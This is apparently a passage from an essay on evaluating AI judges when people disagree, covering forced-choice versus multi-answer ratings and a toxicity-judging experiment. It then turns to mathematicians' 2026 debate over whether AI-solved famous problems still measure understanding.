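|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Fun | 100% | 100% |
| B | 60% | Fun | 100% | 60% |
| C | 60% | Fun | 100% | 45% |

Judge X matches the majority on all three games, while Judge Y matches it on only two because it usually says no to game C. By the usual method, X is the better judge. But X is wrong about the share of players who enjoy a game by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 5 for Y. A publisher who used X would not learn that four players in ten dislike games B and C.

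Keeping all the votes solves this problem, but making each person choose one answer loses information before anyone counts the votes. Suppose four out of ten players say that a game is fun and six say that it is not. If all six are certain, four players would accept the answer "fun". But if three of the six think both answers are reasonable and chose "no" only because they had to choose, seven would accept it. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues proved that no analysis of such votes can recover the difference, even if nobody makes a mistake.

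One recommendation is to let people choose every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option for "both". In simulations, one verdict per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three verdicts per item with an incomplete set.

The researchers also tried this with real data, using five language models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The existing human ratings combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many of the people in this combined group would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or fewer, the majority method selected the best judge. When they assumed 30%, it selected a judge that agreed with people on whether to allow a comment in 55% of cases, while the best judge agreed in 84%. The usual method can therefore work well when few verdicts are in doubt, but the verdicts it collects do not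 show whether that is the case.

Guerdan and colleagues offer a way to validate a judge without assuming that everyone agrees. For example, a judge can predict that 60% of players will enjoy a game, and researchers can check the prediction by asking the players. An accurate prediction doesn't settle whether the designer should make the game, because someone still has to choose between pleasing most players a little and a few players a lot.

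### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians may agree on which theorems stand out and still disagree about why they want them. This disagreement became a public dispute on September 11, 2026, when 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. The Straits Times reports that the declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16.

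According to the declaration, solving problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. Tao and the other medallists describe famous problems as landmarks against which mathematicians could measure their progress. A solution was a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could find one without them. Other mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified those ideas until they became textbook material. The medallists fear that solving problems will no longer indicate understanding if machines produce solutions faster than people can absorb them. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* quotes one of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who compares getting solutions this way to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

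A proxy can still be useful after it stops tracking the goal perfectly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. He thinks machine proofs extend their tools in the same way, and that working out what those proofs mean may force them to consider what is worth understanding. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, also agrees with the medallists about understanding, but he finds it strange to blame machines for pursuing the proxy when universities and journals have rewarded it for decades by counting papers.

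Nguyen's point and the medallists' point are compatible. A correct proof that nobody understands can still be useful, because other proofs can build on it. But a correct proof is no longer evidence that anyone has gained an insight, so counting solved problems has become a worse way to measure progress in understanding. An evaluator that rewards solutions would be reliable for finding usable proofs but misleading as a measure of understanding.

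Other mathematicians reject the idea that understanding is the single goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want to understand and value problems as a means. Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong. The mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* also described a variety of goals, only some of which involve solving open problems.

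This disagreement is compatible with the common weights that Gangloff found. A problem-solver and a theory-builder could both single out a theorem with a long, deep proof, one because it was hard to prove and the other because of the ideas in the proof. As long as hard problems required new ideas, the two standards mostly selected the same theorems, so those selections would have given a judge trained on them little basis for telling the standards apart. AI can now solve hard problems without producing new ideas. Past selections therefore give the judge little guidance on how to rate a correct but incomprehensible proof of a famous conjecture, and mathematicians disagree about how to rate it too.

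Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks there is no consensus on the goals of mathematics. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argues that proving theorems cannot be the goal, because a computer could do that forever by applying the rules of logic to the axioms without regard to meaning. He thinks the goal is to produce and understand high-quality mathematics and to train high-quality mathematicians. He admits that this is circular, since the community decides what high quality means, and its view has changed considerably over time. A judge trained on the community's past choices could contribute to that discussion, for instance by pointing out overlooked theorems, but it would need new examples whenever the community's view changed.
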